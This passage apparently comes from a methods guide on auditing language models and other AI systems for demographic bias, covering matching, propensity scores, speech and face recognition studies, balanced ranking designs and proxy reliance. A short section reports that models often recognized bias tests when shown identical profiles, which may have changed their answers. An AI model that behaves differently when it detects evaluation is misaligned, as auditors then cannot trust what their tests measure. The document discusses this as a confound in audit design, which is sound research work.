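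The experiment also lacked a control that steered with a random or irrelevant vector of the same strength. Steering in almost any direction might make Mistral say "yes" more often. If it did so equally for every group, the rate of non-affirmation would fall while the disparity stayed the same. Results for the worst 10% are especially hard to interpret, because some identities were in that 10% partly by chance and would probably have improved on a second run without steering. The failure of orthogonalization also doesn't rule out the group representation as a cause, because the model's loss of facts about capitals suggests that orthogonalization damaged its knowledge more generally.

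Steering could provide better evidence about the role of group characteristics. An auditor could build a conflict vector from pairs of prompts that describe the same places at war and at peace, then subtract it while the model answers questions about every identity. The auditor would measure whether the variation between identities shrinks more than it does with random vectors. If it does, associations with conflict probably contribute to the disparity. If it doesn't, they may still contribute, because the vector may not have captured how the model represents conflict.

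## Matched cases and balanced sets of candidates

Most of the methods described so far need an input that the auditor can edit. A voice recording or a photograph is harder to edit than a prompt, so audits of speech and face recognition have mostly compared recordings or photographs of real people. But people in different groups also differ in age, region and much else. Matching reduces these differences by comparing each case from one group with a similar case from the other.

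### How matching works

Suppose a model scores five requests for aid from 0 to 100, two from country A and three from country B.

| Request | Income (thousands) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20 | 40 |
| A2 | 30 | 52 |
| B1 | 20 | 42 |
| B2 | 32 | 56 |
| B3 | 80 | 90 |

The average score is 46 for A and 62.7 for B, a gap of 16.7 points. Exact matching pairs requests that have the same income. Here it pairs only A1 with B1, and the gap is 2 points. Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each request with the closest one available, usually within a maximum distance called a caliper. A caliper of 5 adds the pair A2 and B2, which are 4 points apart, so the average gap over both pairs is 3 points. B3 stays unmatched because no request from A has a similar income.

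The auditor then checks how similar the matched groups are. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference, which divides the difference in averages by the typical spread within a group:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/2}}$$

Before matching, the average incomes are 25 and 44 thousand, and the SMD is −19/23 = −0.83. After matching, they are 25 and 26 thousand, and the SMD with the same denominator is −0.04. By a common rule of thumb, an SMD between −0.1 and 0.1 is acceptable. Small differences can still matter. A2 has 10 thousand more income than A1 and scores 12 points higher. At that rate, B2's extra 2 thousand could explain 2.4 of the 4 points between A2 and B2.

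Exact matching soon runs out of pairs as the number of features grows, since seven features with four levels each already make 16,384 combinations. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of research fellowships, about 1,000 observations dropped out for lack of an exact match, which left 13,653. Nearest-neighbor matching copes better, but it needs a single distance that covers every feature. The fellowship study used the Mahalanobis distance:

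$$D = (x_A - x_B)^{\top} V^{-1} (x_A - x_B)$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ list the features of the two cases, and $V$ contains the features' variances and covariances. Dividing by $V$ puts years of age and seconds of audio on a common scale and keeps two closely correlated features from counting twice. Researchers can also combine the methods. *Assessing the effects of maternal HIV infection on pregnancy outcomes* required exact matches on features such as region and age, then chose the three nearest uninfected mothers for each infected one.

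A propensity score reduces all the features to one number. In medicine it is the probability that a patient receives a treatment, given the patient's measured features. In an audit, it is the probability that a case belongs to group A:

$$e(x) = P(G = A \mid X = x)$$

The auditor fits a logistic regression that predicts the group from the features, calculates each case's score, and pairs cases from the two groups whose scores are close. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed why this works. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* explains that treated and untreated subjects with the same score have similar distributions of the measured features. The two members of a pair may still look different, since a woman of 60 and a man of 30 can both have a score of 0.4. The similarity appears only across many pairs, and only if the regression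 is good, so the balance check is essential. If the check fails, the auditor changes the regression and matches again.

### Unmeasured features and missing counterparts

Matching balances only the features the auditor measured. If requests from B also came with better supporting documents and nobody recorded this, the matched requests in the example would still differ in their documents, and the 3-point gap might have nothing to do with the country. A check showing perfect balance on income would not reveal the problem.

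Matching also can't supply a counterpart where none exists. The matched comparison covers incomes from 20 to 32 thousand, so it doesn't show how the model treats rich requesters from A. A regression would fill the gap by extending a line, as it did for the poor Northern countries missing from the gatekeeping study. Matching leaves the gap visible, but it changes the estimand, because the result describes only the matched cases. Researchers plot the scores of both groups to see how many cases lack a match, as *The effect of inadequate access to healthcare services on emergency room visits* does. Auditors of deployed systems face the same two limits when they pair job advertisements, which a later section covers.

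### Black and white speakers in speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential AI audit, used propensity scores to match audio from Black and white speakers. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC, Rochester in New York and Princeville in North Carolina, and the white speakers came from two places in California. After cleaning, the data contained 4,445 audio snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers. The researchers estimated each snippet's score from the speaker's age and gender and the length of the audio, then paired snippets whose scores differed by no more than 0.001. This left 2,141 snippets per group, less than half of the original data.

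The outcome was the word error rate, which counts the words that a system substitutes ($S$), deletes ($D$) or inserts ($I$) and divides by the number of words spoken ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, then 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

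The speakers had also used different words, which the scores did not include. Koenecke and colleagues therefore found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Every system still made more errors for Black speakers, and the average error rates were about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The researchers call the gap equally large. This is true of the ratio, but the absolute gap fell from 16 points to about 10. Short, common phrases are probably easier to transcribe for everyone, so this fall does not show how much word choice contributed. The researchers concluded that the systems had trouble with the pronunciation and rhythm of Black speech, probably because their training data included too little of it.

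Comparing identical phrases also leaves out phrases that have no counterpart in the other group. A speaker of African American English may say "he a pastor", but that phrase can enter the comparison only if a white speaker also left out the verb. The test therefore excludes most of the dialect's distinctive grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied this feature in 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than dropping a final consonant (as in "tes'" for "test"). Grammar may therefore contribute more to the racial gap than a comparison of identical phrases could show.

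Region and recording equipment were also unmatched. Koenecke and colleagues gave two reasons to think region was not the main cause. Error rates were similar in the two Californian locations despite their differences, and they rose with the number of African American English features in a snippet. In Rochester, where speakers used the fewest such features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% and 15% in California. Princeville had the most dialect features and the highest error rate, but it was also the only place where interviewers recorded on cassette tape, so some of the apparent effect of dialect could be due to the tape.

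Later work supports both explanations. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) attributed the disparities to recording quality as well as dialect. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed several differences at once by using speakers from one region who read the same word list under the same recording conditions. Four systems tested in 2022 had average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, though IBM's showed no gap. However, each group had only four speakers. Eight speakers can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a permutation test on speakers could not produce a two-sided p-value below 0.029.

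The problem persists in systems newer than those of 2020. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that speech recognition was less accurate for Black tutors than for white ones, and that further training on Black speech reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. The errors also affected software assessments of teaching. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors when the software used human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared with automatic ones. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent shrank significantly in only two of the datasets. Most of the accents were those of people who speak English as a second language, so this is indirect evidence about race.

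### Generated faces that differ in one feature

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. The test photographs showed members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues pointed out that hair length and skin color were correlated in these photographs. Almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so matching on hair length would have produced few pairs.

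They generated the missing faces instead. An image generator turns a list of numbers $z$ into a face, and each visible feature roughly corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. People rated 5,000 random faces on features such as skin tone, hair length, age and perceived gender. From these ratings the researchers estimated a direction $n_k$ for each feature. To change feature $j$ alone, they moved the face along an adjusted direction $v_j$ that should leave the other features as they were:

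$$z' = z + c\,v_j, \qquad v_j \cdot n_k = 0 \;\text{ for every } k \neq j$$

Without the adjustment, shorter hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers made 1,000 sets of eight faces that covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People then rated all the new images, because the generator did not always produce the intended change. After removing ambiguous or fake-looking faces and those of children and teenagers, the researchers were left with 5,335 images.

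"Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms" trained two gender classifiers and tested them on a copy of the parliament photographs and on generated faces. On the photographs, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect. Women with short hair produced more errors than women with longer hair, and age, makeup and facial hair also affected the error rate. The results from the photographs suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while those from the generated faces suggest adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone.

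This is good evidence that hair length distorted the comparison in the parliament photographs, but weaker evidence that skin color had no effect. Like a model that rewrites text, the generator had side effects. It often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not increase errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier could use the earrings to recognize women, which could hide any increase in errors caused by dark skin. The researchers had not asked anyone to rate earrings, so they couldn't adjust for them. They also did not test the commercial systems from *Gender Shades*.

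*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) later used the same general method and did find racial differences. It tested three research models that judge whether two images show the same person, and they were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces. The two results don't conflict, because the earlier one was for a different task, guessing gender.

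### Squares that balance race against everything else

With text, an auditor can attach any name to any application and so doesn't need to search for matched cases. The simplest design shows the model several identical applications under different names. But such a prompt looks like a test of bias, and the model may respond to it differently than to a normal request. The auditor can instead give the candidates different applications and balance the names across many prompts.

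*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) did this for charitable aid. Each prompt showed four requests for help, and a set of four prompts followed the pattern below, a Graeco-Latin square. The numbers stand for four stories of hardship.

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
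| 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each race appears once with each story and once in each position. If the output $Y$ is the sum of an effect of race $\rho_r$, an effect of the story $q_s$, an effect of position $\pi_p$ and noise, then the average for each race over the four prompts is

$$\bar{Y}_r = \rho_r + \bar{q} + \bar{\pi} + \bar{\varepsilon}_r$$

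The averages $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{\pi}$ are the same for every race, so they cancel when the auditor subtracts one race's average rank from another's. However, the design estimates only an average effect. If a model moved Black candidates down by 0.4 positions when they had the weakest story and treated them equally otherwise, the estimate would be 0.1.

Lukk also used matching to choose the names. From 84 suitable full names, he took five for each combination of race and gender, picking those that people had rated closest to average for competence and hard work. The names may still convey class.

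### The charitable-aid results

Lukk tested 14 models. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White ones (95% interval 0.017 to 0.116), or about one place in every 15 rankings. They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions lower, with an interval that just included zero, and there was no effect for Black claimants. Lukk concludes that the format of an audit can reverse the direction of bias, which could explain why earlier audits disagreed. In these results, only Asian claimants had a significant advantage in one format and a significant disadvantage in the other.

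In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the stories differed too, equal splits fell to 2% of the prompts about race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk infers that tests with identical requests understate the disparities a model produces in realistic use.

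The increase is probably smaller than it looks. These figures are averages of absolute gaps, which random variation in awards makes larger, and equal splits have no such variation. Each model received 120 disguised prompts about race. If individual awards varied by $500 for reasons unrelated to race or story, chance would produce an average absolute gap of about $50 between two groups.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

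In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and three closed ones, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of three areas (hiring, lending and emergency triage), they took 12 profiles from AgentFairBench and added Lukk's 40 names. The models rated one profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four. In the disguised rankings, the profiles came from four quality levels, and squares like the one above placed each race equally often at each level and position.

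The researchers planned 36 contrasts, one for each combination of three areas, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian names each against White names, and female names against male names). None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the main test, the Black-White difference in hiring changed by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.17.

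Black names may still have had a small advantage in the ratings. They scored 0.047 points higher in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half of what Lukk found for aid. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points. The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be significant in a study with one test but misses the threshold of about 0.0014 (0.05/36) for a family of 36 tests. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a small, consistent advantage would fit these results.

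### Which effects the data exclude

To find out how large an effect their data could exclude, Vohra and Ravikiran ran equivalence tests like those in the pain study described earlier. Their margins $\delta$ were Lukk's published effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. An estimate $\hat{\tau}$ passes if its whole 90% interval lies inside the margin:

$$-\delta < \hat{\tau} - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{\tau} + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

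The table shows the results for Black names. The detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, the effect size that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting. For lending and triage rankings, the figures for the far end of the interval are the lowest possible because they assume an estimate of exactly zero.

| Outcome | Standard error | Detectable effect | Far end of 90% interval | Margin | Published size excluded? |
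|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking (150 sets) | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.174 | 0.067 | No |
| Hiring, ranking (750 sets) | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |
| Lending, ranking | 0.047 | 0.132 | at least 0.077 | 0.067 | No |
| Triage, ranking | 0.083 | 0.232 | at least 0.137 | 0.067 | No |

No estimate from the lending and triage rankings could have ruled out a penalty of the published size. For hiring, the researchers added 600 sets of candidates after seeing that the first 150 were too few. They disclose this and exclude the extra data from the 36 planned contrasts. The combined estimate was +0.008, with a 90% interval of about −0.036 to +0.052.

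Even this result does not directly contradict Lukk. The 0.067 margin comes from his finding about Asian names, but the 750 sets give a bound for Black names, for which he found no ranking penalty. A fair test of the reversal needs an equally precise estimate for Asian names.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, with intervals well above zero. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but those intervals included zero, so the check is weakest at the sizes in dispute. The check also tests only the statistics, not whether the models detected race from the names, which the researchers did not measure.

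### When the two groups see different applications

To see whether wording mattered, the researchers in the hiring audit reworded the instructions in two ways. One version seemed to show a large penalty for Black names, of 0.32 rating points, but the schedule that assigned names to applications had produced it. There were 12 applications and 40 names, and because both numbers are divisible by 4, each application was paired with only every fourth name on the list, which put Black names on weaker applications.

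Under the original instructions, the applications that received Black names in this test had averaged 2.96, and those that received White names had averaged 3.39. With the first rewording, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43. Subtracting the gap that was already there removes the effect:

$$(3.01 - 3.43) - (2.96 - 3.39) = -0.42 + 0.43 = +0.01$$

The researchers' regression on shared applications estimated an effect of −0.01, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.06. They then reassigned the names so that every application was paired with each group equally often, and the effect stayed near zero. Before the reassignment, the second rewording had shown an apparent effect of only +0.01, even though its raw gap was just as large. When names and applications are confounded, a regression may attribute the same gap to either one, which probably happened here. A table of average application quality by group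 would have revealed the problem before any model was prompted.

### Ties, test recognition and listing order

Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give candidates equal ranks. The models always tied four candidates who had the same profile and differed only in race. They also always tied candidates whose names were all from one group and whose profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. They never tied candidates whose profiles differed in quality.

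The comparison with hobbies suggests that the models may simply treat equal candidates equally, a possibility that Lukk also raises. This weakens his suggestion that the equal splits came from training that targeted race and gender in particular. He noted that models rarely split money equally between claimants whose reasons for needing help differed, but those reasons, unlike a hobby, are relevant to the decision.

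Alternatively, the models may recognize the test and behave accordingly. The researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. The table gives the share of answers that called the request a test of fairness or bias.

| Candidates in the request | Multiple-choice question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Same profile, different races | 100% | 89% |
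| Same profile, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no comparison between groups, so the 74% must come largely from the question, which offered "fairness or demographic bias" as an option. The open answers are more informative and suggest that varying the profiles disguises the test. They can't show whether recognizing the test causes the ties, because the models recognized it in nearly all the sets of identical profiles and tied all of those sets.

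Listing order had a clearer effect. In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference is not significant, so we can't say that order matters more than race or gender. Still, an audit that always listed White candidates first could report a racial gap caused only by the order, and the squares prevent this.

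### Two readings of the disagreement

Vohra and Ravikiran attribute the reversal to Lukk's materials rather than to a general feature of ranking. They ran his aid requests on their five models and got estimates in the same directions as his, −0.064 positions for Asian claimants and +0.193 rating points for Black claimants. Both intervals included zero, and the one for Black claimants ran from −0.133 to +0.544, so the rerun neither confirms nor refutes his results.

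They also suggest that part of the reversal may come from Lukk's instructions, which told the models to rank everyone without ties. The evidence for this is thin. Some models gave tied ranks anyway, and when Lukk counted those as zero differences, the Asian penalty only fell from 0.067 to 0.065. In the disguised prompts, Vohra and Ravikiran's models never used ties, though ties were allowed, while the Asian penalty in Lukk's disguised prompts was 0.075.

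A more likely explanation for the difference is the spread in quality. Lukk wrote stories meant as plausible substitutes for one another, so a name could easily decide which of two ranked higher. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately mixed strong and weak profiles, which made a name less likely to change the order. A change was still possible, because listing order did move the rankings. An auditor could settle the question by ranking hiring profiles of nearly equal quality, with and without ties allowed, and using enough sets to detect an effect of 0.067 for Asian names.

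## Measuring whether reliance on a correlated feature is justified

A model that responds to income rather than group membership may still treat people improperly. A lender's model that rejects applicants with low incomes may be sound if income predicts repayment. It is harder to defend if income doesn't predict repayment, or if the model gives income far more weight than its relationship to repayment justifies. To judge the model, an auditor needs a rule about which features may influence the decision and a measure of how much influence the evidence supports.

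### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) explains, occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group, and usually covers unintended discrimination. An employer can defend such a practice by showing "business necessity", meaning that the practice is relevant to the job. In causal terms, according to *Mind the Gap* (2024), the ban on disparate treatment rules out a direct effect of the attribute, while disparate impact can also cover indirect effects.

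Views have changed on how strong the defense must be. Until the mid-1970s, courts required employers to prove strict necessity, according to *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022). Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*. But in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Under its opinion, employers need only show that a practice is "reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose". The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

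The statute itself still covers disparate impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the statute should apply to AI as to any other screening device, and that the test is whether the tool measures what the job requires.

### Splitting an indirect effect between features

An indirect effect of group membership, unlike a direct one, runs through other features such as income. Pearl gives the example of an employer who is not allowed to ask about gender and has no other sign of it. Any remaining preference for men or women must be an indirect effect.

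Whether an indirect effect is acceptable depends partly on which features carry it. *PopResume* separates job-relevant qualifications, such as education and experience, from proxies, such as names and addresses. A proxy is an input that tracks a protected attribute which the model is not shown. The same method works for other decisions. Suppose a lender may consider income but not postcode, and its model produces these approval rates:

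| Country on the form | Incomes typical of | Postcodes typical of | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | 62% |
| A | B | B | 60% |
| A | A | B | 46% |
| A | B | A | 54% |
| A | A | A | 38% |

Write $Y(c, i, p)$ for the approval rate with country $c$, incomes typical of $i$ and postcodes typical of $p$. The total gap of −24 points splits into a direct and an indirect effect:

$$\text{Direct} = Y(A,B,B) - Y(B,B,B) = -2, \qquad \text{Indirect} = Y(A,A,A) - Y(A,B,B) = -22$$

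Lower incomes reduce approval by 14 points with B's postcodes and by 16 points with A's. *PopResume* averages the two:

$$\text{Through income} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([Y(A,A,B) - Y(A,B,B)] + [Y(A,A,A) - Y(A,B,A)]\big) = -15$$

The same calculation gives −7 for postcodes, and the two parts add up to −22. A lender that is allowed to use income but not postcode would have to explain the −7 and the direct −2.

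*PopResume* applied this split to 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. Qualifications and proxies both carried a significant effect in 53 of them. Only qualifications did in six, and only proxies did in another six.

It also reports a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumés did not state the protected attribute, and explains this by saying that the models inferred it from details such as names. This seems to conflict with the definition of a direct effect, because a model that reads only the résumé can't respond to gender when every word stays the same, and an effect that runs through a name is indirect. The analysis merged variables with many values into broader categories, so it may have counted part of the influence of names as direct.

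### From permitted features to justified weights

Allowing a lender to use income does not settle how much income may affect its decisions. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that a permitted feature with unlimited influence can still be used to discriminate. Its example is redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighborhoods and so shut out Black borrowers. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) leaves the choice of permitted features to law and social consensus, but argues that the size of the effect through those features should not be arbitrary.

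*Mind the Gap* specifies that if a path is permitted, the group should affect the model's score through that path as much as it affects the real-world outcome. If group A's lower incomes reduce repayment by 5 points, the model's predicted repayment should also fall by 5 points through income.

The approval rate may fall by more than the repayment rate, because a cutoff turns small differences in score into opposite decisions. With a cutoff of 0.50, an applicant who scores 0.51 gets the loan and one who scores 0.49 does not. We therefore can't directly compare the −15 points in the lending example with a 5-point difference in repayment. An auditor who sees only decisions needs a set of reference decisions about the same cases.

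### Simulated patients and a hidden group

Wu and Xiao (2026) built such a reference in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. They asked four models which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the main setup, each patient had twelve numeric fields. Eight always affected true risk. The other four were proxies, whose values depended partly on membership of a group that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers set how much the proxies added to true risk, from zero upward. The prompt also listed eighty other patients with their risk scores, so that the models could work out how the fields related to risk.

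For each of 99 pairs, the researchers picked one patient as the target and made two versions of the prompt. In one, the target had the proxy values that this patient would have as a member of group 1, and in the other, the values for group 0. Everything else about the two patients stayed the same. Each version ran in both listing orders. Let $q_p(a)$ be the share of the two listing orders in which the model chooses the target of pair $p$ under group setting $a$. The proxy-specific effect is the average change in that share over the $n$ pairs:

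$$\text{PSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big[\,q_p(1) - q_p(0)\,\big]$$

Wu and Xiao call this the model's reliance on the proxies. A value of 0.20 means that setting the target's proxies to group 1's values raises the target's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points. Since the group is not in the prompt, the effect is entirely indirect.

### The true rule and a regression on the same examples

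The study compares each model's reliance with two references, one of which is the true risk rule applied to the same pairs. Suppose the other patient's risk is 1.0, and the target's eight informative fields add up to 0.9. If the proxies add 0.2 under group 1 and nothing under group 0, the target's risk is 1.1 under group 1 and 0.9 under group 0, so the choice should change with the group. If the informative fields add up to 1.3, the target should come first either way. The justified effect therefore depends on both the weight of the proxies and how many pairs are close, and it is zero if the proxies have no weight.

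A model can't see the true rule, so it would be unfair to expect a perfect match. The other reference is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same eighty examples. If $X$ holds the examples' fields and $y$ their risk scores, the estimated weights are

$$\hat{\theta} = \left(X^{\top}X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y, \qquad \sigma = 0.5,\; \tau = 1$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in the scores, and $\tau$ reflects how large we expect the weights to be before we see any data. The $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ term pulls the weights slightly toward zero. The regression has some advantages over the language models, because it correctly assumes that risk is a weighted sum and uses the true size of the noise. Wu and Xiao present the regression as one reasonable standard rather than the only one.

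### Reliance that hardly follows the evidence

The table gives reliance in percentage points when the proxies had neutral names, such as "oxidative stress ratio". At the highest weight, the proxies accounted for about a third of the variation in true risk.

| Weight of the proxies | True rule | Regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
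| 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| 0.45 | 17 | 13 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| 0.60 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 32 |

When the proxies carried no information, the models still relied on them by 21 to 29 points. GPT's 29 comes from a single run, and two later runs averaged 21. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the regression's was zero, and 21 points when the regression's was 23. An audit that recorded only how often decisions changed would show nearly the same result in both cases, although almost all of the 24 points is unjustified and the 21 points are close to what the examples support.

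To summarize the adjustment, Wu and Xiao fitted a line to the four levels:

$$\text{PSE}_{\text{model}} = \alpha + \gamma\,\text{PSE}_{\text{regression}}$$

A slope $\gamma$ of 1 means the model adjusts as much as the regression, and 0 means it doesn't adjust at all. Pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, the slope was 0.05 (90% interval −0.04 to 0.13). When the evidence supported 10 more points of reliance, these models added about half a point. GPT's repeated runs gave a higher slope of 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53), still far below 1.

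The models did poorly on the whole task, ranking 30% to 38% of the pairs wrongly when the proxies were uninformative, compared with 2% for the regression. They may be bad at learning weights from a long list of numbers, in which case they would misuse any uninformative field, whether or not it tracked a group. Switching an uninformative field unrelated to the group would test this. Even then, the difference between groups would be real, since a model that overuses a field will favor the group with higher values. When the prompt stated the weights, Sonnet's reliance fell to exactly zero in the test with six fields.

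DeepSeek's reliance on uninformative proxies was 24 points overall, but about 3 points among pairs where it gave the same answer in both listing orders. This restriction removes every pair in which the switch changed the answer in only one order, so it would lower the estimate even if the effect were real. Still, the drop suggests that the proxies mostly influenced DeepSeek's choices when listing order also mattered.

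Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance. Qwen's accuracy in ranking pairs was 15 percentage points higher at the highest proxy weight than at zero, but 12 of those points came because the true ranking moved toward choices Qwen had already made. In another test, Sonnet had similar error rates with two sets of examples (27% and 26%), but its reliance was +10 points with one set and −8 with the other.

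### Numbers, levels and codes

The excess may occur because models treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each uninformative proxy into quarters and labeled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes, which carry the same information but have no order.

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
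|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels than on the codes, though DeepSeek's interval includes zero. Order is only part of the explanation, because Qwen's reliance on the codes was still 10 points. Exact numbers had a larger effect on Sonnet than levels did (21 points against 9), but they also give the model more detail.

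Field names also affected reliance. In prompts without examples, Sonnet's reliance fell from 20 points to −1 when the researchers gave the same values social names, such as "community health index". This may be because a healthier community suggests less need, or because training has made the model less likely to rely on such fields. With eighty examples, however, Sonnet's reliance on the fields with social names was 19 points, although they still predicted nothing.

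An auditor can repeat the display test on a real system by replacing income bands or neighborhood deprivation scores with arbitrary codes. If the model then relies less on the feature, it was responding partly to the order of the values. The test doesn't show how much reliance is justified, because some reliance on a real income band may be justified.

### A change of insurer in hospital records

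Wu and Xiao also used records of 43,355 Black and white diabetes patients discharged from US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Sonnet chose which of two patients should get a follow-up call first. The risk rule used nine clinical fields and came from a regression that predicts readmission within thirty days. The rule was weak and would rank a readmitted patient above another patient only about 60% of the time. The proxies were the patient's insurer and the source of admission, and neither counted toward risk.

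Replacing these two categories with ones drawn from the other racial group's distribution moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.9). But the replacement changed the categories of only 379 of the 1,200 target patients. It switched just 42 of them into or out of the group with Medicaid or no insurance, so it was a weak test of whether Sonnet uses the insurer at all.

The researchers therefore changed every target's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. They also added a weight for Medicaid to the risk rule and recalculated the examples' scores. Under the new rule, the change justified a shift of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3 points.

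This is a large excess, but the 10.4 depends on a weight the researchers invented, not on recorded readmissions. Wu and Xiao did not report results for the same change of insurer under the original rule. Sonnet may have learned too much from the examples, or it may have already associated Medicaid with poor health from its training. The order of the values can't explain the result, because insurers have no order.

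### When the reference is wrong or missing

Outside a simulation, the auditor has to estimate the true outcome from records, which may be biased. Suppose 20% of both insured and uninsured patients need to return to hospital, but a quarter of the uninsured patients who need care stay away because of the cost. The records will show readmission rates of 20% for insured patients and 15% for uninsured patients, so a regression fitted to them will make being uninsured look like a sign of good health. An auditor who relies on that regression would approve a model that gives uninsured patients lower priority, and would find a shortfall in a model that treats equally sick patients equally.

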